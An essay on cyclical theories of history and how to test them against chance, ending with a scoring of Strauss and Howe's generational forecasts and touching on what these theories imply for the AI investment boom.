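# Cyclical theories of history and expectations about advanced AI

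## What cyclical theories of history claim

A cyclical theory of history holds that societies repeatedly pass through the same sequence of phases for reasons internal to the society. Such a theory must explain how each phase brings about the next and how the last leads back to the first, so a list of similar wars or market crashes is not enough. Droughts that ruin a kingdom every few decades don't qualify either, because the cycle is in the climate rather than the society.

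Cyclical theories of history are very old, and several modern versions have found wide audiences. People now use them to judge whether investment in artificial intelligence (AI) will end in a crash, whether AI is arriving during a political breakdown, and whether things will settle down afterwards, as they did after earlier upheavals. A theory's popularity, its predictive accuracy and its effect on behavior are easily confused, but a popular theory can be wrong and still influence how people invest and vote.

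### The rivals

Kuukkanen's survey of the field, *Philosophy of History and Historiography*, lists the cyclical view of history alongside views of it as progressive, regressive, law-governed or contingent, among others.

Believers in steady progress, such as the Enlightenment philosopher Condorcet, hold that humanity moves towards a better civilization and does not return to earlier conditions. Believers in one-way stages agree that history has a direction but divide it into distinct periods. Hegel thought that the ancient East recognised the freedom of one ruler, Greece and Rome the freedom of some people, and modern Europe the freedom of everyone. Marx thought that conflict between a society's productive forces and its property relations drives history from primitive communism through slavery, feudalism and capitalism to socialism and communism. Marx's theory has phases and an internal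 cause, as a cyclical theory does, but its sequence does not repeat.

Theories of stages and theories of cycles can be hard to tell apart. The eighteenth-century Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico thought every civilization goes through the same stages because human nature is the same everywhere. For any single civilization, this is a theory of stages, but Kuukkanen classifies it as cyclical because in Vico's account the stages recur and society renews itself.

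The remaining rival view is that history has no overall pattern. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Philosophy of History*, Daniel Little illustrates this view with a possible explanation of the fall of Rome: trouble supplying armies in the German winter, stubborn resistance in Palestine, administrative decay in Britain, population pressure in Egypt and a run of inept commanders in Gaul. If large events come about this way, historians can explain them afterwards but have no reason to expect the same causes to come together again in the same order.

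In *The Decline of the West*, the German writer Spengler (1918) argued for cycles over progress by comparing history to a caterpillar's growth. Nobody who watches a caterpillar grow day by day expects it to keep growing for years, he wrote, yet people extend the line of human progress without any natural limit. He had a point about extrapolation, but we know when caterpillars stop growing because we have watched a great many of them, and nobody has watched a great many civilizations. Little objects that the last three millennia do not offer much support for a single fixed process of development, and that writers like Vico and Spengler reached theirs by picking out one factor and treating it as the cause of everything. He does not reject all large-scale explanation, since disease and the efforts of states to raise revenue seem to him to explain some big features of the past. His objection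 therefore counts much more against a universal timetable than against the idea that certain pressures tend to produce certain results.

Cycles and progress can also coexist. Neil Howe, an American writer whose generational theory is among the best-known modern cyclical theories, allows that history may be "a progressing spiral", in which each cycle starts from a new point.

### From Polybius to Toynbee

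In Book 6 of his *Histories*, written in the second century BCE, Polybius described kingship decaying into tyranny, aristocracy into oligarchy, and democracy into mob rule, until the people find a master again and the cycle restarts. He thought each form of government had an inherent vice, as iron has rust, which emerged when power passed to heirs who had never known the hardships their elders had fought to end.

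In the *Muqaddimah* (1377), the North African statesman and historian Ibn Khaldun attributed the rise and fall of dynasties to group feeling, the solidarity that lets a people conquer and rule. He argued that luxury and the struggle for exclusive power erode this solidarity, money runs short, and a neighbouring people takes over and founds its own dynasty.

Spengler compared each great Culture to a living organism that ripens and decays, driven simply by its inner nature. He openly scorned historians who looked for causes and effects, which makes his theory hard to test that way.

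In *A Study of History*, the British historian Arnold Toynbee argued that a civilization breaks down when its creative minority loses its creative power and the majority stops following it, or follows only under compulsion. He attributed breakdowns to people and denied that any cosmic law causes them.

Some of these mechanisms are still in use. Polybius's grandchildren, who no longer value a freedom they did not have to win, closely resemble the generations in Howe's books. Ibn Khaldun's quarrelling elites and empty treasuries reappear in quantitative form in present-day work on political instability.

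### Counting years or measuring conditions

The distinction that matters most for judging any of these theories concerns what keeps the time.

In a fixed-period theory, the cycle has a roughly constant length, so if the last crisis began in year *t* and the cycle lasts *T* years, the next crisis begins around *t + T*. Spengler came close to this. In *The Decline of the West, Volume 2* (1922), he gave cultures about a thousand years of flourishing and a thousand of decline. To place the West in this cycle, he compared it with the ancient world, matching the years 1800 to 2000 with the Hellenistic period and the First World War with the transition from Hellenistic to Roman times. He then used Roman history to predict the West's future, which he called "predetermining history".

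In a feedback theory, the phases cause one another, and the loop takes as long as it takes. Ibn Khaldun's account of money is a good example:

1. A young dynasty lives simply, spends little and taxes lightly.
2. Success brings luxury, which spreads from the court to the city, and soldiers and officials need higher pay.
3. The ruler puts duties on goods in the markets. When those no longer cover the bills, he seizes property.
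4. The soldiers, grown soft and bold, have to be bought off, which costs still more.
5. Border provinces break away, and the same shortage of money and loyalty sets in again within a smaller territory.

None of these steps depends on a set number of years. Ibn Khaldun noted that a feeble dynasty can last a long time because its subjects have obeyed for so many generations that they cannot imagine doing otherwise.

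Feedback of this sort tends to produce swings when the correction comes late. If a heater's thermostat hangs in the next room, the heated room gets too hot before the heater switches off and too cold before it switches on again, and the temperature keeps swinging. Moving the thermostat closer makes the swings shorter and smaller. Historical feedback is far messier, so its swings are irregular. A forecaster who believes in feedback therefore has to measure conditions, such as wages, tax receipts or the number of people competing for high office, and cannot rely on dates alone.

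Polybius wrote that someone who understands the cycle may misjudge how long a change will take but will very seldom mistake the stage a state has reached. This view is sensible but also convenient, because his prediction that Rome's decline was sure to follow "some day" has no date and so can never be proved wrong. A feedback theory is testable only if it specifies which conditions count, how to measure them, and what level of them should bring on the next phase.

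Fixed-period theories do produce dates, but their proponents are tempted to stretch them. In Howe's scheme an era, or "turning", lasts about 21 years. According to *The Fourth Turning, starring Mavis Staples*, a March 2026 essay about his latest book on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, Howe starts the present Crisis in 2007 or 2008. A Crisis of average length would end in about 2029, but even the climax was still four or five years away when the essay appeared, which puts it in 2030 or 2031. A few years of slack is reasonable in human affairs, but it also makes a prediction more likely to be counted as correct.

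The two kinds of theory differ in whether they can be used to predict how a new technology would affect the cycle. Suppose AI changed how quickly wages fall behind, or how many elite jobs exist. A feedback theorist can trace that change around the loop and work out whether the cycle should speed up, slow down or stop. A theorist who proposes only a fixed period, without explaining what produces it, cannot tell whether that period would still hold.

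### Four modern families

Most cyclical theories that people now apply to AI belong to one of four families. William Strauss and Neil Howe developed the generational theory. The long-wave family goes back to the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev, and the economist Carlota Perez developed a version centred on technological revolutions. Peter Turchin, who trained as a biologist, studies "secular" cycles, meaning cycles that last for centuries. The investor Ray Dalio writes about cycles of debt and world power.

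| Family | Proposed cause | Claimed length | Where it places the 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generational (Strauss and Howe) | Each generation grows up in one kind of era and, once in charge, reacts in a way that brings on the next | About 80 to 100 years, in four turnings | In the Crisis, the last of the four turnings |
| Long-wave (Kondratiev, Perez) | Bursts of investment and new technology spread through the economy and then run out | About 40 to 60 years | Disputed: the end of one wave, the start of another, or Perez's turning point between speculative build-out and broad use |
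| Secular (Turchin) | Popular hardship, competition among elites and a weak state build pressure together | Two to three centuries | In a phase of disintegration, with a high risk of political violence |
| Debt and power (Dalio) | Debts outgrow incomes while wealth gaps and rival states strain the existing order | Roughly 80 years, with wide variation | Late in the cycle, as monetary, political and international orders break down |

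The generational theory relies most on timing, although it also has a mechanism, since its period is based on the length of a human life. Turchin's theory relies most on measurement. Long-wave theorists disagree about whether their waves have a regular length, and Dalio combines a rough cycle length with a set of indicators.

All four families of theory put the 2020s at or near a time of trouble, but they are not independent evidence for it. Their proponents have lived through much the same recent history, including the 2008 financial crisis and the growing bitterness of American politics, and could fit their theories to it. There is also no particular reason for cycles of 50, 80 and 250 years to turn bad in the same decade. However, Strauss and Howe published their theory in the 1990s and Turchin made his forecast in 2010, so neither simply described the 2020s after the fact, and their forecasts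 deserve a proper check against what happened.

### Frames, complacency and fatalism

Even a theory that predicts badly can work as a frame. A frame is an account of what kind of event something is, which suggests what will come next and what to do. Little, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentions the question of whether the 1967 disorders in Detroit were a riot or an uprising. The deaths and fires are the same under either description, but someone who sees a riot will think first about policing, while someone who sees an uprising will think first about grievances. Theories of history frame events on a larger scale. Kuukkanen writes that beliefs in progress, decline and recurrence have different practical implications for how a society faces its future.

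Perez's and Dalio's theories suggest different responses to the boom in AI investment. Companies are spending enormous sums on chips and data centres before earning the profits needed to repay them. An investor who thinks in Perez's terms sees a familiar pattern in which speculators overpay and a crash ruins many of them, but the equipment and know-how remain. This investor expects the technology to spread and benefit most people after governments reform their institutions, and so would try to survive the crash and work on the reforms. An investor who thinks in Dalio's terms sees a heavily indebted country, late in its cycle, racing a rival power. This investor would regard a crash as part of a wider breakdown and try to protect their savings from it.

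Both investors expect a crash, so a crash would not show which of them was right. They disagree about the twenty years after it. Both also assume that AI is the kind of thing that has happened before.

Critics associate two attitudes with cyclical thinking, and people often use the words for them loosely. One is complacency, which means expecting a good or familiar outcome without action to secure it. The familiar outcome need not be pleasant. Someone who shrugs off a coming crash because a recovery always follows is complacent about the recovery.

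The political scientist Francis Fukuyama made a charge of this sort against Howe in a 2023 review, which the U.S. Intellectual History Blog essay discusses. Fukuyama complained that in Howe's scheme progress inevitably follows crisis, and anxious readers can take comfort that everything is heading the right way. Some passages in Howe support the complaint, but others contradict it, including a flat statement that the cycle "does not guarantee good or bad outcomes". Finding out whether readers actually become complacent would require studying them, because a book's wording is poor evidence about its readers.

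Fatalism is the belief that the outcome is fixed whatever anyone does. Spengler is the clearest example. He wrote that every Culture has an "inevitable destiny", a late, rigid stage he named Civilization. But a person can believe in cycles without being a fatalist. Polybius thought a state could hold off decay for a long time by mixing monarchy, aristocracy and democracy in one constitution. Lane (2026), in *Plato to Polybius on Constitutional Change*, compares this mixed constitution to a pendulum with several weights, each able to knock another back into place when that one swings too far. Polybius still expected Rome to decline eventually, so he was a fatalist about the end but not about the centuries before it.

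Toynbee also used his theory as a reason to act. In *Has America Neglected Her Creative Minority?* (1962), he told American readers that whether gifted people ever get to lead a society is "an open question", and that the answer depends partly on how everyone else treats them. He urged school authorities to protect able children instead of penalising them in the name of equality.

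## How to tell a historical cycle from chance

Checking whether something bad happened is a weak test of the forecasts of Strauss and Howe or of Turchin. Something bad usually happens, so a forecaster who knows nothing will often be right.

### What a forecaster has to specify

To score a forecast, a reader needs to know the event that would count, the dates it must fall between, the probability the forecaster gives it, and the base rate, which is how often such events happen anyway.

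Old forecasts often lack the first of these. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) looked for lessons in past forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and was mostly disappointed. Some forecasts were clear enough to check. In 1972, forecasters predicted that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. But in 1964, others predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable.

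"National crisis" is a loose description, more like "reliable" than a measurement such as 380 parts per million. It could cover a banking crash, a pandemic or a disputed election, so a forecaster who decides afterwards what counts can almost always claim to have been right.

Forecasts are also hard to judge when they don't state probabilities. Muehlhauser points out that a forecaster who is right half the time has done well if they claimed 50% confidence, but badly if they claimed 90%. Most of the long-range forecasters he looked at gave no figure, or wrote "possibly" or "likely", which readers interpret very differently.

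### How often chance would be right

Suppose national crises occur at random, once every 20 years on average, and a recent crisis doesn't change the chance of another. If we divide a 20-year window into *n* equal slices, with *n* large, each slice has about a 1/*n* chance of containing a crisis. The chance that none does is about (1 − 1/*n*)^*n*, which approaches 1/*e*, or about 37%, as *n* grows. The chance of at least one crisis in the window is therefore 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%.

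The same reasoning applies to yearly probabilities. If an event has probability *f* each year, the chance of at least one in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, which comes to 63.4% over a century. People who estimate this intuitively may add the yearly risks and get 100%, or average them and get 1%.

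A correct forecast of "a crisis within 20 years" is weak evidence for the theory behind it. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable a crisis was if the theory is right, compared with how probable it was by chance. If the theory made a crisis certain and the probability by chance was 0.63, the ratio is about 1.6. Someone who had given the theory a 10% chance of being right should now give it about 15%.

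The window and the definition of the event make an enormous difference:

| Average gap between events, if they are random | Chance of at least one in 20 years | Chance of at least one in 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 86% | 26% |
| 20 years | 63% | 14% |
| 80 years | 22% | 4% |

A theorist who confidently named a three-year window for an event that rare, and got it right, would deserve serious attention, since a guess would be right by chance only about one time in 27. A theorist who forecasts something on the scale of a civil war and then counts a bad recession as a success has moved from the bottom row to the top, where a chance match is much more likely. If crises are random, a long quiet period doesn't make the next one overdue.

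### Scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. Tetlock and colleagues mainly use the Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 95% chance of a crisis in the next 20 years and another gives the base rate of 63%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the first scores 0.0025 and the second 0.14 if the crisis comes. If it doesn't, the first scores 0.90 and the second 0.40. When crises are random, the first forecaster averages about 0.34 over many windows and the second about 0.23, yet the first is ahead after one window 63% of the time. This makes theories of 80-year cycles hard to judge, because there has hardly been time for more than one window.

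The logarithmic score is −ln *f* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *f*) if it doesn't. It penalizes overconfidence much more heavily. The prophet's penalty for the miss is 3.0, against the rival's 1.0, and anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. Tetlock and colleagues recommend it for catastrophes for that reason. It penalizes people who dismiss every warning of collapse as heavily as people who are sure a collapse is coming. Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

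### Waves from random numbers

Base rates deal with single events, but many cyclical theories rest on measures that rise and fall over time, such as prices, growth or unrest. In the 1920s the Soviet statistician Eugen Slutsky showed that random events can add up to produce long waves in such measures, even when nothing else is driving them.

A few digits are enough to see how. The first twenty decimals of pi, which behave like random digits for this purpose, are 1 4 1 5 9 2 6 5 3 5 8 9 7 9 3 2 3 8 4 6. They jump about with no pattern. Now add them five at a time, moving along one place each time:

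20, 21, 23, 27, 25, 21, 27, 30, 32, 38, 36, 30, 24, 25, 20, 23

The sums show a small rise that peaks at 27, then a large one that reaches 38 before falling back to 20. The large rise happened only because 8, 9, 7 and 9 fell close together by chance. Each sum shares four of its five digits with the next, so a run of high digits raises several sums in a row and takes a while to drop out. Many things in history may work this way. A year's harvest depends on many days of rain, and a government's debts depend on many years of wars and windfalls.

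Slutsky did this on a larger scale, with numbers drawn in a government lottery. The English version of his paper, *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes* (Slutzky, 1937), spells his name differently. He added the digits ten at a time and plotted part of the result beside an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877. Both plots showed the same kind of booms and slumps. He then summed the sums again and measured the lengths of the upswings and downswings, which varied by 48.6% of their average. For 93 real business cycles in twelve countries, the figure was 47.0%.

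The waves could also be regular. After Slutzky subtracted the slower movements from one section, its waves kept nearly the same length for six periods. Every regular stretch eventually broke up, and a different rhythm replaced it. He warned that anyone with only a short series, as economists usually have, would be tempted to think it strictly periodic.

A wave of this kind persists for a while but doesn't recur on a schedule. In the ten-digit sums, a high value makes the next value likely to be high too. But two sums ten places apart have no digits in common, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Similarly, a theorist could be right that a country is in a slump and that slumps last for years, and still have no idea when the next one will start.

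Barnett (2006), in *Chancing an interpretation*, distinguishes a "real" from a "statistical" reading of Slutsky. On the real reading, the economy itself adds up shocks, so the booms and slumps are genuine even though no regular cycle produces them. On the statistical reading, the researcher may have created the waves by smoothing the data with a moving average, the same operation Slutsky performed on lottery numbers. A long wave that appears only after smoothing is therefore suspect. This is an obvious concern with the long waves of Kondratiev, who worked at the same Moscow institute as Slutsky.

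So we should ask whether a historical curve looks more regular than accumulated accidents would. In *A random walk down the road to war*, Conybeare (1990) tested 481 years of data on war and prices and found no evidence of regular cycles. War behaved as a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random change. A random walk is the extreme case of Slutsky's sum because it includes every past shock.

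### Too few cycles, and too much choice

Astronomers have the same difficulty, but they can test their methods on far more objects than there are countries. Quasars, the cores of some distant galaxies, flicker at random, with slow changes larger than quick ones. One research team searched 243,486 quasars and reported that one brightened and dimmed every 5.2 years, based on about ten years of observations. Vaughan, Uttley and colleagues (2016), in *False periodicities in quasar time-domain surveys*, generated 100,000 artificial series from each of two random processes and searched them in a similar way. One or two in every thousand looked periodic, and most of these false cycles had repeated fewer than three times. At that rate, a search of 243,486 quasars would find several hundred false cycles.

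More repetitions help rule out chance, but even three or four may not be enough. According to *Detection of periodic signals in AGN red noise light curves* (2021), steep random noise of this kind can imitate a regular wave for that many cycles, particularly when the apparent period is longer than about a third of the record. For the 250-year history of the United States, a third is about 83 years. Strauss and Howe get more cycles by starting their series in fifteenth-century England, but the extra cycles only help if England then and America now belong to one continuous process.

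Small samples also make it hard to predict the next crisis. Suppose a theorist has five crises, separated by gaps of 70, 95, 80 and 105 years. The average gap is 87.5 years, which could suggest a cycle. But the usual 95% prediction interval for the next gap, which accounts for having only four gaps, runs from about 32 to 143 years. If the last crisis ended in 1945, the predicted range for the next is 1977 to 2088. Even with seven gaps and the same average and scatter, the interval would be 47 to 128 years.

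Those four gaps are fairly even. If crises came at random, four gaps that even would turn up less than one time in a hundred. The pattern would therefore need explaining, provided somebody had fixed the list of crises before measuring the gaps.

If crises strike at random, on average once every 20 years, a theorist can still find a cycle in them. Say the theorist starts counting at one crisis, proposes an 80-year cycle, and accepts a match whenever a crisis falls within ten years of a due date. Each due date has a 63% chance of a match, so four in a row match about 16% of the time. A theorist who also tries cycles of 60 and 100 years will find at least one that fits in about 39% of random histories, and can raise that figure by trying other starting points or other countries. About sixteen crises would occur over 320 years. If four fit the 80-year cycle, the theorist has to classify the other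 dozen as minor incidents, and someone who already believes in the cycle can easily do that in good faith.

The futurist Bryan Alexander, in a 2018 review of Strauss and Howe's *The Fourth Turning* (1997), complains that their survey of English history includes the Wars of the Roses and the Glorious Revolution of 1688 but leaves out the English Civil War, which he thinks was at least as important and which came at the wrong time for their cycle. He credits them with admitting that the American Civil War does not fit their scheme properly.

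The remedy is to estimate how many matches chance would produce and compare that with the number found. *A morphological search for stable year-scale modulation in gamma-ray blazars* (2026) makes this comparison for 120 astronomical objects, two of which received the top rating for periodicity. Random noise put through the same procedure would produce 1.3 top ratings on average, and two or more 38% of the time, so the two could easily be due to chance. The comparison is much harder in history, because readers seldom know how many periods and starting dates a theorist tried before settling on one.

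### Popper's objection

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that even the most careful use of data could not establish a law of historical development. He considered the evolution of human society a unique process. Ordinary causal laws operate within it, but a law describing its whole course could not be tested, because there is only one case. He also rejected using a long trend in place of a law, because a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, so a population may grow for centuries and then stop.

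Believers in cycles will answer that they have many cases, since many dynasties have fallen. Popper accepted that history repeats itself in some respects, but he thought the repetitions happen in very different circumstances and give us no good reason to expect the latest one to keep following the earlier ones.

Popper later offered what he considered a proof that predicting the future course of history is impossible "for strictly logical reasons", as quoted in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will only discover later, because anyone who could state the discovery now would already have made it.

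Like Little's objection to Vico and Spengler, this objection counts much more against a complete timetable than against modest claims, though it is especially strong for periods of rapid invention. The claim that states that can't pay their soldiers tend to lose provinces does not depend on foreseeing any discovery. It is a conditional prediction, like the example the website Farnam Street uses to explain what a law can do, that a ceramic cup will shatter if you drop it from more than two feet. Popper did not object to predictions of this form.

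A cyclical theorist can therefore forecast, for example, that if wages and tax receipts fall below stated levels, the probability of serious political violence in the next ten years is 70%, against a base rate of 40%. Comparing enough of these forecasts with what happened would show whether the conditions matter. But if the theorist sets the levels only afterwards, they can explain away every failure by saying the conditions weren't quite met.

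The other option is retrodiction, which means testing the theory on past cases that weren't used to build it. Turchin has tried this, and its great advantage is that nobody has to wait eighty years for the result. But hindsight can bias the researchers' judgments. A historian who rates popular hardship in France in the 1780s, for example, already knows that a revolution began in 1789. Retrodictions are more convincing when the researchers fix their measures in advance and include many countries that had no upheaval.

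### How long-range forecasts have turned out

Cyclical theorists make long-term forecasts, which forecasters of every kind find hard. The largest of the checks described here is *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which Muehlhauser commissioned. Mullins extracted forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and was able to check whether 435 of them came true. A forecast counted as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years.

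| Method | Correct | Checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and gaming | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 | 61 | 16% |

Two smaller categories have 15 forecasts between them, too few to judge. Economic forecasts were the least accurate of any subject, with 17 of 91 correct.

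Mullins's data do not support her conclusion that every method beats an uninformed guess, which she puts at 21%. Expert opinion scored below 21%, and her test could show only that it was not significantly worse than guessing. She also left out twelve extreme cases, all failures, before running the tests. Muehlhauser does not find the 21% baseline convincing.

The ranking of methods is also shaky, because almost all the expert opinions came from one 1964 RAND Corporation report and all the qualitative trends came from one NASA document. The RAND experts may have taken on harder questions. Forecasts of more than 20 years did about as well as ten-year forecasts (36% against 34%), but longer forecasts are allowed a wider margin of error. A 25-year forecast gets a 15-year window, while a ten-year forecast gets a six-year window.

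Tetlock and colleagues have the newest results for forecasts that ran for a full 25 years, and their forecasters gave probabilities. They asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057. The specialists also did better than they would have by always forecasting the true base rate, which no one could have known at the time. Expertise did not help with borders, where specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, though both groups beat the base rate.

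So some long-range political forecasting works, but the evidence is thin. The nuclear result depends on 15 specialists and on three countries that changed status (India, Pakistan and North Korea). The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

Newer results, over shorter periods, are less encouraging. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier tournaments. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of their 172 questions to come due. Individual forecasters failed to beat two crude rules, that nothing would change and that the current trend would continue. They did especially badly on AI. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and subject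 experts 24.6%. Short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with people's views on long-run risks, so a good recent record is little help in deciding whose account of the coming decades to believe.

Those two crude rules are also a fair benchmark for cyclical theories. They do well because most things carry on as they were, but they miss every turning point. Cyclical theorists claim to predict turning points, so a theorist who called several in advance, within narrow dates, would have done something neither rule can do.

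## Generational turnings and their dated forecasts

In the late 1980s, William Strauss and Neil Howe wanted to tell American history as a succession of generations, Howe recalls in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 202*. Historians usually describe what everybody was doing in 1851, then in 1852, rather than following one group of people as it ages. Without looking for a cycle, Strauss and Howe noticed that similar kinds of generation kept appearing in the same order, and they developed the theory of turnings from that pattern. Strauss died in 2007, so Howe has made the later revisions alone.

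### How one era produces the next

Howe explains the mechanism with a graph that has time on the horizontal axis and age on the vertical one. Each life is a diagonal line, and an event is a vertical line that crosses the diagonals at different ages. In a big war, adults tell children to keep out of the way and twenty-year-olds to go and fight, so the two groups learn very different things from it.

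The cycle then runs as follows:

1. An era shapes the children and young adults who live through it.
2. People born within about 21 years of each other, roughly one phase of life, share these experiences and develop a common character.
3. Every two decades or so, each generation moves up a stage, from childhood to young adulthood, then midlife, then old age. People with a different upbringing take charge.
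4. They react against the conditions they grew up in, the public mood changes, and a new era begins to shape the next children.

The cycle of turnings works as feedback with a long delay. Howe describes it in terms of the supply of and demand for order. In a High, institutions supply plenty of order and people want it. In an Awakening, institutions still supply it, but the young no longer want it. By the Unraveling, both supply and demand are low. In a Crisis, supply is still low, but people have begun to want order again, and they fight over whose order it will be.

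Strauss and Howe assign each generation one of four recurring archetypes. Prophets are moralists who grow up after a Crisis. Nomads are pragmatic survivors who grow up with little protection. Heroes are team-minded and grow up with more protection, and Artists are deferential and grow up during a Crisis.

| Turning, with latest dates | Children | Young adults | Midlife | Elders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
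| High, 1946–1964 | Prophets (Boomers) | Artists (Silent) | Heroes (GI) | Nomads (Lost) |
| Awakening, 1964–1984 | Nomads (Generation X) | Prophets (Boomers) | Artists (Silent) | Heroes (GI) |
| Unraveling, 1984–2008 | Heroes (Millennials) | Nomads (Generation X) | Prophets (Boomers) | Artists (Silent) |
| Crisis, 2008–early 2030s | Artists (Generation Z) | Heroes (Millennials) | Nomads (Generation X) | Prophets (Boomers) |

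Growing up in a depression or a war plausibly leaves a mark on people, but it's less clear that it leaves the same mark on everyone born over 21 years. Howe cites a UCLA survey of college freshmen. He says that in the late 1960s they preferred a meaningful philosophy of life to being very well off by three to one, and that ten years later, as Generation X arrived, they preferred money by two to one. But by Strauss and Howe's own dates, the last Boomers were born in 1960 and started college in about 1978. Unless opinion flipped within a year or two, most of that change happened among Boomers.

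A person's birth year is the current year minus their age, so surveys of 18-year-olds can't separate the effect of a new generation from that of new times. Freshmen in 1979 may have wanted money because of how their parents raised them, or because inflation was high. Researchers can only tell these explanations apart by assuming something about one of them.

Babies are also born every year, so biology doesn't sort people into distinct generations. Events have to do that, and at roughly the right time. Strauss and Howe accept that accidents happen in any era, but, as Alexander notes, they insist that society's response is what matters. The stock market crashed in both 1929 and 1987, but only the 1929 crash changed the country. That is a fair point, but it means nobody can recognize the start of a Crisis until they have seen the response.

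### Testing the calendar

*The Fourth Turning* (Strauss and Howe, 1997) puts the length of the full cycle, or saeculum, at roughly 80 to 100 years, but the Crises it identifies fit this range rather badly.

| Crisis | Begins | Years since the last one began |
|---|---|---|
| Wars of the Roses | 1459 | – |
| Armada crisis | 1569 | 110 |
| Colonial wars and Glorious Revolution | 1675 | 106 |
| American Revolution | 1773 | 98 |
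| American Civil War | 1860 | 87 |
| Great Depression and Second World War | 1929 | 69 |
| Present Crisis, as Howe now dates it | 2008 | 79 |

Only two of the six gaps are between 80 and 100 years, though a third is close at 79. Measuring from the end of each Crisis to the end of the next gives gaps of 107, 110, 90, 71 and 81 years, and again only two are in that range.

The gaps between Crises are still fairly even. If Crises came at random, six gaps this even would occur only about three times in 10,000. But Strauss and Howe drew up the list while looking for a pattern, so this is much weaker evidence than that probability suggests.

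If we accept the list anyway, forecasters had five gaps to work with in 1997 and have six today.

| Method | Forecast from 1929, using five gaps | Forecast from 2008, using six gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 2023 | About 2100 |
| Same gap as last time | 1998 | 2087 |
| Straight-line trend in the gaps | 1993 | 2072 |
| 95% prediction interval around the average | 1973–2073 | 2055–2144 |

A forecaster using five centuries of history in 1997 could only have narrowed the date of the coming Crisis to a range of a hundred years, and the range for the next Crisis is nearly as wide. Strauss and Howe got their date of 2005 much more simply, by adding about twenty years, the length of a turning, to the mid-1980s, when the Unraveling began. A Crisis in 2008 is therefore some evidence about the length of recent turnings, but hardly any evidence about whether the pattern goes back to the Wars of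 the Roses.

The gaps also shrank from 110 years to 69 before widening again, which is a difficulty for a theory that ties the length of the cycle to the length of a human life. The independent modeller mikebert, in *The Paradigm Model*, calculates that Strauss and Howe's generations shortened abruptly, from about 26 years before 1822 to 20 afterwards. He points out that the ages at which people take on each role in life would have had to change too. Howe, by contrast, said in a May 2020 talk that longer lives have lengthened the present cycle, as reported in Advisor Perspectives' *Neil Howe the Pandemic and the Fourth Turning* (2020). But lives also got longer between 1860 and 1929, when the gap was the shortest on the list.

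### Upheavals in the wrong season

The English Civil War broke out in 1642, and Parliament's side executed the king in 1649. Strauss and Howe place both events in an Awakening, their term for a time of religious revolt. This has some merit, because religion played a large part in the war. However, a war that abolished the monarchy also fits their description of a Crisis, in which a new civic order replaces the old one. If it counts as a Crisis, the 106-year gap between the Crises before and after it splits into gaps of 73 and 33 years.

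Their next Crisis begins in 1675 because King Philip's War, between New England colonists and Native Americans, began that year. Until then the list follows events in England. If it had continued to do so and started this Crisis with the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the gap between the starts of the two Crises would have been 119 years.

Highs are supposed to be upbeat times of strengthening institutions, and Howe gives the 1810s and the 1870s as examples. British troops burned Washington in 1814. The 1870s brought a financial panic, a disputed presidential election and a violent national rail strike. Someone placing these decades in the cycle from an undated list of events could easily call either one a Crisis.

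The American Civil War is an even more serious problem, though Strauss and Howe are open about it. They say it came about ten years too early, and their Crisis lasted only from 1860 to 1865, compared with 17 to 29 years for the other completed ones. The generation that grew up around it was scarred, so that cycle has no Hero generation. Alexander notes that they resort to the choices of individual people to explain this anomaly.

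The Civil War damages the theory more than the word "anomaly" suggests. In the theory, young Heroes do the fighting and building that carry a country through a Crisis. The United States got through the Civil War, ended slavery and rewrote its constitution without any Heroes. The war was one of only three completed Crises since the dispute over independence began, so a third of the best-documented cases lacked an essential part of the mechanism.

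### Scoring the 1997 forecast

*The Fourth Turning* makes an unusually definite forecast, quoted at length in Supply Side Liberal's *William Strauss and Neil Howe's American Prophecy in 'The Fourth Turning'* (2018). Strauss and Howe wrote, "Around the year 2005, a sudden spark will catalyze a Crisis mood", and predicted that before 2025 America would "pass through a great gate in history" on the scale of the Revolution, the Civil War, or the Depression and Second World War together. They expected the climax in about 2020 and the resolution in about 2026, but left open whether the Crisis would end in ruin or a golden age. They wrote that the rhythms of history reveal only "the timing and dimension" of the Crisis, so it's fair to judge their forecast on those.

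| Forecast | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spark about 2005 | Financial crisis of 2007–08 | Close |
| Climax about 2020 | Pandemic, mass protests and a disputed election, but Howe puts the climax later | Missed, on Howe's own dating |
| "Great gate" before 2025 | Nothing on the scale of the Civil War or the Second World War | Missed |
| New national consensus, resolution about 2026 | The country remains bitterly divided | Missed |

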